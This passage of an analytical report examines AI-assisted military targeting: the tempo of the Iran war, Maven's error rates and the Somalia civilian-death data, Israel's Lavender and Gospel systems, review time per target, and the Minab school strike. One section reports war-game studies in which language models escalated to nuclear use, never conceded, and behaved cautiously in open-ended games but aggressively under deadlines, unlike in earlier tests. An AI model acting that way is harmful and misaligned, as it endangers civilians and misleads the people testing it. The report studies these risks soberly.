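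Observers judge the war differently because they measure it against different goals. In November, Hegseth called it a historic military victory "by every measure". *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, an October commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, says the campaign achieved much of what it set out to do against Iran's navy and missiles. But it calls the overall record "decidedly mixed" and suggests that the war may have increased Iran's reach beyond its borders. In July, Shuker and Milburn (2026) went further in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, writing that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace.

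Fast targeting may still have helped. A slower campaign might have hit fewer launchers, and more Americans might have died, though this cannot be tested. But Hegseth had written in January that "speed wins", without qualification. The campaign's commanders praised its speed, but nearly eight months after the ceasefire the United States still had no settlement.

### Speed and orientation

Students of Boyd point out that he put orientation at the centre of the OODA loop because it guides the other three stages. A side's beliefs about the war affect what it looks for, which options it considers and how it interprets the results. A force that acts quickly on a wrong belief makes its mistakes sooner and has less time to notice them.

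Suppose Blue believes that Red's strength lies in its missile launchers and learns to strike each one within an hour of spotting it. Red responds by mining a strait that much of the world's oil passes through. Blue still decides and acts much faster than Red in the contest over launchers, but that contest may no longer decide the peace terms. The Iran war fits this pattern fairly well. Iran also changed how it fought. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran now had better information about its targets and was combining missiles with drones to make its attacks more effective. In Boyd's terms, Iran's commanders had reoriented despite weeks of rapid strikes.

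Supporters of AI can answer that the software also helps with orientation, because it gives analysts more time to think. That is true if commanders let analysts spend the saved time thinking, but it could equally go to processing more targets. Davis (2019) describes another limit in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, written at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. AI is far better than people at finding needles in haystacks of data, "as long as you know what you are looking for". Users of a program trained to find launchers will not learn from it that launchers no longer matter.

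The strongest argument for speed comes from cases where a few minutes decide whether a strike succeeds. In the 1991 war, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American aircraft could reach them. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), an Army officer recalls this as an example of what slow, manual targeting used to miss. Even a perfect understanding of the enemy's strategy would not have helped a pilot who arrived ten minutes late. Davis cites a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found that linking sensors, software and command systems was well suited to finding missile batteries in the field.

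A modest gain in speed can matter a great deal against a target like the launcher in the earlier example, which reaches its tunnel after 40 minutes. Halving the time for four of the five steps makes the strike 1.67 times as fast, which turns a certain miss into a possible hit. The gain in the air planning cycle is not much smaller, at 1.43 times, but it only gets a bomb 22 hours sooner to a warehouse that would still have been there without the speedup.

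The value of speed depends on whether it lets a military act before a deadline set by the enemy or the target. Launchers, incoming missiles and troops about to open fire have to be hit quickly. Factories mostly don't, and the White House counted 1,450 industrial targets in Iran. A fixed target can still have a deadline, for example if workers are about to move the machinery out, but staff usually have time to check for one. This suggests keeping fast procedures for fleeting targets, much as doctrine already separates dynamic from deliberate targeting, but it gives little reason to speed up all targeting.

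### When both sides speed up

The analysis so far has assumed that only one side becomes faster, but advocates themselves assume that rivals are adopting AI too. A simple game shows the consequences. Blue and Red each choose whether to keep their targeting slow or make it fast. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to Blue and the second is its value to Red. The units are arbitrary, and higher is better.

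| | Red stays slow | Red goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue stays slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Blue goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red stays slow, Blue gets 4 by going fast and 3 by staying slow. If Red goes fast, Blue gets 2 by going fast and 1 by staying slow. Going fast is better for Blue whatever Red does, so it is Blue's "dominant" strategy. The same is true for Red, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it helps explain why an officer may dislike the race and still want to take part.

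The result depends on the 2 in the bottom right. Suppose two fast forces are so likely to stumble into a war neither wanted that the outcome is worth 0 to each. If Red stays slow, Blue still does better by going fast, getting 4 rather than 3. But if Red goes fast, Blue now gets 0 by going fast too and 1 by staying slow. Going fast is no longer always Blue's best choice, because that now depends on what Blue expects Red to do.

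If q is the probability that Red goes fast, Blue can expect 3 − 2q from staying slow and 4 − 4q from going fast. These are equal when q is one half, so Blue should stay slow if it thinks Red is more likely than not to go fast. If mutual speed is worth −8, because it might end in nuclear war, Blue should stay slow once the chance that Red goes fast exceeds one in ten. Going fast is the better choice whatever Red does only if mutual speed is worth more than 1, which is what a slow side gets against a fast one.

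This change doesn't make restraint safe, because when both sides are slow, each can still gain by speeding up alone. As in a game of chicken, each may try to go first in the hope that the other will then hold back. Staying slow together becomes stable only if the reward for being the only fast side drops below 3. At 2.5, for example, a side that trusts its rival to stay slow has no reason to speed up, although one that expects a fast rival may still want to match it.

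The Iran war offers rough evidence about that reward, since the United States found and struck targets much faster than Iran did. It did a great deal of damage but did not get the settlement it wanted, so 4 may be too high. The war can't establish the right number, though, because the United States was also far stronger in almost every other respect, and a fast China facing a slow America might gain much more.

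The game leaves out a good deal, including that real forces can be fast in some tasks and slow in others. A country might automate the defence of its ships, where a delay could be fatal, and keep a slow process for nominating targets on the enemy's mainland. Countries also choose repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last year. That helps restraint only if each side can see what the other is doing, which is difficult because an army can speed up its software without building anything visible to satellites.

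### What mutual speed might cost

Software that can find a conventional missile launcher before it hides might also find a nuclear one. Davis warns that a country might come to believe it could destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike and shoot down the rest. Even a mistaken belief could be dangerous, because the rival might fire early in a crisis to avoid losing its weapons. He also thinks that better intelligence can make relations more stable when it helps leaders make informed decisions. For example, a leader who can see that the other side's launchers are still in their garages has less reason to panic.

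No one has fought a war in which both sides had fully modern AI targeting, so researchers have turned to simulated crises. In early work, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites that result and describes a larger exercise he ran, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

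On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then, at the same moment, each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

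Every game included nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. When one player made a nuclear threat or went further, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

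The result most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 played more aggressively when it faced a deadline. Twelve of the games had a fixed final turn and nine were open-ended. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious, lost every match against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time. A tester who had seen only these games would have thought it a restrained adviser. In the games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent of its matches.

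Payne's sample is small. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single game moves its percentages by about seven points. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. The tournament had no human players for comparison. The deadlines also existed only within the game's story, so the models could reason as fully on the last turn as on the first, which a hurried officer could not do.

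A bigger difference between these games and target nomination is that Payne's models acted as heads of state, while MSS ranks targets for people who answer to one. We can't tell from his results whether mutual speed is worth 2, 0 or −8. They do make it harder to assume that an AI adviser will advise restraint in a crisis, and give some reason to fear that time pressure will bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed.

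On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel leaves both countries free to speed up their targeting, but it could make doing so less dangerous. If one government's software contributed to a mistaken strike, that government could explain this before the other side retaliated. The players in Payne's games had no sure way of doing that. The explanation would have to arrive in time, and the other side would have to believe it. If retaliation takes 30 minutes, officials have less than that to discover the error, agree to admit it and reach the other side.

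## Are the nominated targets the right ones?

A force gains little from striking quickly if it has misidentified the targets on its list. When software searches for something rare, most of the targets it nominates can be wrong even if it misidentifies only a small share of the objects it examines.

### A hundred launchers among ten thousand vehicles

A hypothetical country has 10,000 large vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 90 launchers, along with 495 of the 9,900 lorries, tankers and buses. These 495 are false positives, vehicles wrongly flagged as targets. Only 90 of the 585 nominations are right, or about 15 per cent.

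In general, if r is the share of vehicles that are launchers, h the share of launchers the detector finds and f the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags, the share of nominations that are right is

rh ÷ (rh + (1 − r)f)

A list that is 15 per cent right can still be useful to analysts who mean to examine every flag, because they have 585 vehicles to look at instead of 10,000. It would be a terrible list of things to bomb, because 85 per cent of the vehicles on it are wrongly flagged.

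The same detector does much better where targets are common. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a war in the western Pacific in which merchant ships have had time to leave, so nearly everything remaining in an area is hostile. If 50 of 100 ships are hostile, the detector flags 45 of those 50 and two or three of the others, so about 95 per cent of its nominations are right. Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, says people have given her this as a reason to accept weaker algorithms at sea than in a city. The argument relies heavily on the merchant ships having left.

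A second source of evidence can remove most of the false entries from the list of launchers. Before the detector is used, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A launcher is 18 times as likely as another vehicle to set off the detector (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99. If intercepted radio signals have the same error rates, and their errors are independent of the camera's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99. The table shows what happens if the force nominates only vehicles that every source has flagged.

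| Evidence required | Launchers nominated | False positives | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Camera and independent radio intercepts | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Three independent sources | 73 | 1 | 98% |
| Two sources, when half of the camera's false positives also fool the other | 81 | 260 | 24% |

Each extra source also loses some launchers, because it misses a tenth of those that remain. The last row matters most in practice. A decoy built to look like a launcher may fool both a satellite and a drone, and two agencies may each file the same informant's rumour as their own. The number of data sources that feed MSS is therefore a poor guide to how many independent reasons an analyst has to believe that any one target is real.

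### How often the software is right

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are about 60 per cent for the software and 84 per cent for human analysts. They come from Manson's early 2024 Bloomberg article about the XVIII Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as the share of objects each identified successfully in tests. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. The developers have since retrained and replaced models, so these numbers describe an older system.

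They also leave out the number a targeting board most needs, the share of nominations that are right. A success rate of 60 per cent seems to mean that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 real objects, which is h in the formula. The summary gives no value for f, the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged. If Maven found 60 per cent of the launchers in the example, about 11 per cent of its nominations would be right if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other vehicles, and 86 per cent if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent.

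Manson's book gives examples of Maven's false positives. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where it was first used in the field in 2017. The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, it would make 1,000 in a sector 10 kilometres by 10. Even if the sector held 50 Russian tanks and Maven found all of them, only about one detection in 20 would be a tank.

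Analysts would presumably throw out most of those errors at a glance, so the figure describes their workload more than the bombs that fell.

Performance also depends on where the software is used. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with blown-off turrets also caused errors. Supporters can reply that engineers know how to fix this. Manson told Bateman that in the early weeks of the Russian invasion, the Americans gathered fresh satellite pictures, retrained the algorithms overnight on the column of tanks outside Kyiv, and began to find things. But training one algorithm might take 10,000 correctly labelled images, and an army usually has the fewest pictures of a new enemy when the war begins.

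An enemy who knows about the software will also hide from it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one developer's estimate, but it comes from a war in which both sides have had years to adapt. Camouflage mainly makes the software miss real targets, but an enemy can also use decoys to make it nominate false ones.

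Newer public tests are scarce, and none seems to repeat the comparison between Maven and analysts. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (November 2026) reported a test by the American company Vals AI in which leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets. One comparison gave 14 systems the same AI-generated picture with different prompts. One prompt described a realistic scene with wounded people and medics, and another said the picture came from a computer game. An artificial picture can reveal a kind of mistake but not how often it would happen in a war. Manson says that the language models used with Maven don't find targets in images, so the test is more relevant to anyone considering using them for that.

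All these percentages measure whether the software recognises an object. American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, one night in 2019. Most surveillance was pointed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

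If Barakat's account is true, the algorithm detected a vehicle that was really there, which would count as correct in a test of image recognition. The mistake was about who was inside, and more accurate detection would not have prevented it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's larger aim was to find out whether civilians became safer or less safe after Maven arrived. He worked with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, and The Intercept published the results as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the table adds the deaths per strike.

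| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is the figure closest to a measure of accuracy, but it is based on small numbers, about nine strikes in the earlier period and at least 31 in the later one. If the true share had been one in five throughout, there would still have been about a 15 per cent chance of nine or fewer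 harmful strikes among the first 64.

The rules of the campaign also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without software. Shabibi's "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, so his comparison does not isolate the effect of loosening the rules or distinguish it from the effect of Maven.

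Maven was also not in steady use throughout the later period. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, and came to use it only after a contractor helped them. The comparison still counts strikes carried out while it was disconnected as "after Maven".

There is also a smaller doubt about the records. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people recording them changed partway through the second period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a lower estimate of 91 civilian deaths for the entire campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with reasonably good reporting or American confirmation. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in four years, so he seems to include deaths with weaker evidence, or Airwars has since revised its records. Counts of the strikes differ too,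 but a tally from US Africa Command's data, cited by Common Dreams, also shows a steep rise, with 48 strikes in all eight years of Barack Obama's presidency and 63 in 2019 alone.

Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role. The data support his more careful conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. They are also consistent with Maven having made each strike slightly safer while looser rules made each strike much more dangerous. The result is stronger evidence against the promise that AI would visibly protect civilians than it is evidence that the software caused the deaths.

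### Gospel and Lavender

Nobody outside the military knows which targets in Somalia came from software, but Israeli intelligence officers have described in some detail how software nominated people and buildings in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported most of these accounts in two investigations for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, *"A mass assassination factory"* in November 2023 and *"Lavender"* in April 2024. The Guardian published related accounts.

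On its website in November 2023, the Israeli military described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which nominates buildings, as a tool for producing targets quickly. It said the system automatically extracts up-to-date intelligence and gives a recommendation to a human researcher, and that the goal is for the machine's choice to match the person's completely. Abraham's sources said the targets included private homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Little is known about how Gospel weighs evidence about a building, and no error rate has become public.

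According to the six intelligence officers Abraham interviewed for the second article, Lavender's developers fed it information about known militants, and it learned which features they shared. It then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise the score. Officers chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it were added to a list of potential targets. At its peak, the list held as many as 37,000 names.

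The officers said that the army approved wide use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. This figure is the share of nominations that were right, unlike the 60 per cent reported for Maven. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Some had the same name as a militant, and others had a phone that a militant once used.

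For 90 per cent of its list to be right, Lavender could have wrongly flagged only about one person in 600, or 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people. If it had wrongly flagged one in 100, the list would have included nearly 22,000 mistakes, and with the same number of correct names, only about 60 per cent of it would have been right.

A sample of several hundred is large enough to make sampling error a minor concern. The definition of a correct answer matters more. One officer said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the term equally loosely, they would have marked some of the same errors as correct. Even correctly identifying someone as a member does not establish that they are a lawful target, since a clerk in an organisation's civilian ministry does not lose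 protection by working there. The figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when staff took the sample. An officer told Abraham that the number of names kept changing with the cut-off, and that lowering it brought in police and civil defence staff.

According to the same accounts, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. The sources also said that the army often struck suspects at home at night, because they were easiest to find there, and that in the early weeks it permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army's commanders set those limits, so even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed them.

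The military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

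The two versions overlap more than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources and ranks people by the result could fit both descriptions, and an army can have a rule requiring independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. The main dispute is over what analysts actually did. Six people with direct experience gave Abraham broadly consistent accounts. This is considerable evidence, but they spoke anonymously and nobody outside the army has inspected the software or its records. The 90 per cent figure comes only from the officers' descriptions of an internal check.

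### A list that never runs out

Israel built such systems because, in its earlier and shorter wars in Gaza, the air force sometimes ran out of prepared targets within days. The military set up a targets directorate in 2019 to speed up target production. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the air force attacked. By early November 2023, less than a month into the war, the military said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets.

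Commanders understandably want this, because an air force with no targets left has to stop, hit the same places again or wait for analysts while the enemy is still firing rockets. One of Abraham's sources recalled constant pressure to bring more targets once the existing ones were finished. American officials have a similar ambition. The Economist's review quotes an estimate from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that language models allow the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. Even if people caught nearly every error and 98 per cent of those targets were right, the force would strike 100 wrong ones a day.

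Later nominations on a list are usually less likely to be correct than earlier ones, because fewer real targets remain. In the launcher example, after the force has destroyed 80 of the 100 launchers, 20 remain among the same 9,900 other vehicles. The same detector finds 18 of them and still flags 495 other vehicles by mistake, so the share of correct nominations drops from 15 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

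Staff who want more nominations can lower the detector's threshold. Suppose it now finds 98 per cent of the original 100 launchers but wrongly flags 15 per cent of everything else. This adds eight launchers and 990 false positives to the list, so fewer than one in 100 of the additional nominations is right.

When a target list runs out, the enemy may have little left worth striking, or the analysts may have reached the limit of what they know. Either is a reason for commanders to ask whether the bombing should continue in its present form. If software can always add another target, commanders lose that prompt to reconsider, although they could restore it by watching the error rate as closely as the length of the list.

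### Whether AI can spare civilians

Maven's builders hoped it would spare civilians. In an extract from her book in Breaking Defense (2026), Manson writes that supporters also expect AI to limit friendly-fire deaths. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team wrote afterwards that the victims would have been alive if the project had not been delayed. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot.

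Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly argues that software comparing old and new satellite pictures might have detected the changes to the school site in Minab. Nobody can rerun the events to test any of these claims about what would have happened.

An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. In a small test, the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, and it detected the man in less than a second. One clip is weak evidence, particularly since the software also mistook trees for people. But false positives do much less harm when software warns crews about civilians than when it nominates targets. Mistaking a tree for a shepherd may delay a strike by a minute, while mistaking a tanker for a launcher may kill the driver. A detector that is right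 only 15 per cent of the time could therefore still be useful as a warning, unless false warnings become so frequent that the crew ignores them.

An opponent of Google's early work on Maven complained to Manson that people always promise AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he agrees that the overall effect is unclear. Modern War Institute (2026) notes that algorithms can search more data than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

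Better identification can also solve only part of the problem. Even perfect recognition would not have prevented the half of the Afghan incidents cited by Crootof in which forces presumably hit their intended targets but civilians were too close. Finding a suspect can even conflict with protecting civilians. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, says that forces may find a suspect more easily at home at night, when children and other relatives are there too.

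The number of strikes matters as much as the care taken over each one. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but let a force carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Supporters could fairly answer that the extra strikes might end the war sooner or stop missiles that would have killed people elsewhere. Whether they do depends on what the extra targets are, and the later entries on a long list are the most likely to be wrong.

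## Can people still check what the machine nominates?

Reviewers are supposed to catch wrong entries on a target list before an attack, but they have less time for each entry if the list grows faster than the number of reviewers.

### Seventy-two seconds per target

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets an hour to 20 reviewers who have no other duties. Each reviewer gets 50 of them and can spend 72 seconds on each. In general, n reviewers who receive r nominations an hour have

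3,600 × n ÷ r

seconds for each nomination. If two people must look at every target, each look lasts only 36 seconds. Even that is longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender.

The figure of 1,000 an hour is less certain than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. But according to Hvylya, which summarises Manson's book, Whitworth had retired in November 2025. In a May 2025 speech quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), he described the Army goal that Probasco had reported in 2024, which was to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as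 well as choose them. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* suggests that Admiral Cooper has since more or less confirmed that US forces reached that goal, but Cooper said only that hours of work now take seconds and gave no hourly figure.

The distinction matters because many decisions are easy. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are detections a person can reject in ten seconds, such as a tree with a yellow box around it. They take 9,000 of the 72,000 seconds that 20 people have in an hour, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if reviewers can tell at a glance which cases are difficult, and a wrong entry that looks routine will get only ten seconds.

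The strikes on Iran came at a much slower rate. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 14 an hour. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had 84 minutes for each target. On the first day, when US forces struck 1,000 targets, the reviewers would have had 29 minutes for each. These estimates are generous, because reviewers also have to consider the targets they reject. If they rejected four targets for every one they accepted, they would have had under six minutes for each on the first day.

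Checking a building properly could easily take longer than that. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to read the target folder, 10 to find a recent satellite picture and compare it with an older one, 5 to search maps and public websites, and 5 to look in other intelligence databases. At 25 minutes each, checking 1,000 nominations an hour would require 417 reviewers. Vetting often also involves a query to another agency, which could take days.

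### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. The most detailed account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

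The two-storey school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

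In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a tool that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, known as MIDB, as a product of the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

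NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. Those two details are hard to reconcile, because seven years before the strike was early 2019, when the walls had already been standing for about two years. The picture may have been older than reported or not sharp enough. If it did date from 2019, a closer look might have been enough to raise doubts.

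In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Central Command wanted to hit the Guard's naval forces early because they can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Staff loaded the Minab site into MSS with its old classification, along with many other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken hours, but the officials said that much of the work took several minutes with MSS.

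Some of Central Command's staff expected MSS to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Users may have assumed that MSS compared its sources because it shows so many of them on one screen.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check, but none reviewed the site. Their review was optional, though it had become routine in recent years, and commanders had also decided not to involve them in planning. Under Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut such teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for vetting, the other optional check. A former senior intelligence official said skipping vetting would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign, The Decoder reports.

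Sources give different death tolls but agree that most of the dead were children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites the local prosecutor's count of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The news outlet Drop Site interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and also counted at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Iranian state television channel Press TV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and Klare gives more than 170.

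### An unpublished report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials. A preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

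The main investigation began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. As far as is known, the Pentagon still hasn't published it. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

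United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Los Angeles Times. They said the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military target, as the duty of precaution requires. Their finding is about the whole process and does not settle what part the software played.

Until the report appears, the account of that part depends on anonymous sources. It is more credible because the officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry, Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen other people, and anyone can check the satellite pictures. But officials who opposed Hegseth's cuts may have been more willing to talk about them.

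### Bad records, haste or misplaced trust

Nobody has shown that AI chose the school by itself. Klare describes AI's role as unclear, though he also writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list. That phrase could mean that software found the targets, ranked them, or was loaded with a list that people had compiled. According to the officials, people made the old classification and MSS handled it later. The software may still have influenced how high the site ranked.

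Albergotti blames people. His sources, who included former military officials, said the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command built over decades and military lawyers kept under review. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, so it wouldn't be needed to find a well-known barracks. The school was easy to find in public sources such as Iranian business listings, where Reuters found it.

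His sources were probably right about where the error came from, but he was too quick to declare the suspicion of AI mistaken. His article appeared in March, months before the inquiry's details came out. Poor record-keeping explains why the record was wrong, but reliance on MSS may help explain why nobody noticed before the missiles were launched. Staff who think a computer is looking for stale intelligence have less reason to look for it themselves.

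Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the terms of the contract.

This defence is partly reasonable, since a company can't correct a classified database it does not run. But if MSS was never meant to detect stale intelligence, some of the staff who used it to plan a war misunderstood one of its most important limits. Palantir has former senior officers at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They were close enough to notice such a misunderstanding, though there is no evidence that any did. The Pentagon, which trains the users and sets the rules,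 had more responsibility for correcting it.

Haste seems to have made matters worse. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from hurrying in response to an attack, especially when a country has chosen when to start the war. The school could not move, so if reviewers needed another day, the commander could have left it off the first day's list and struck it later.

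Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also blamed the decline of targeting as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Maven was just starting then, so software can't have caused that shortage, although the shortage makes software more tempting.

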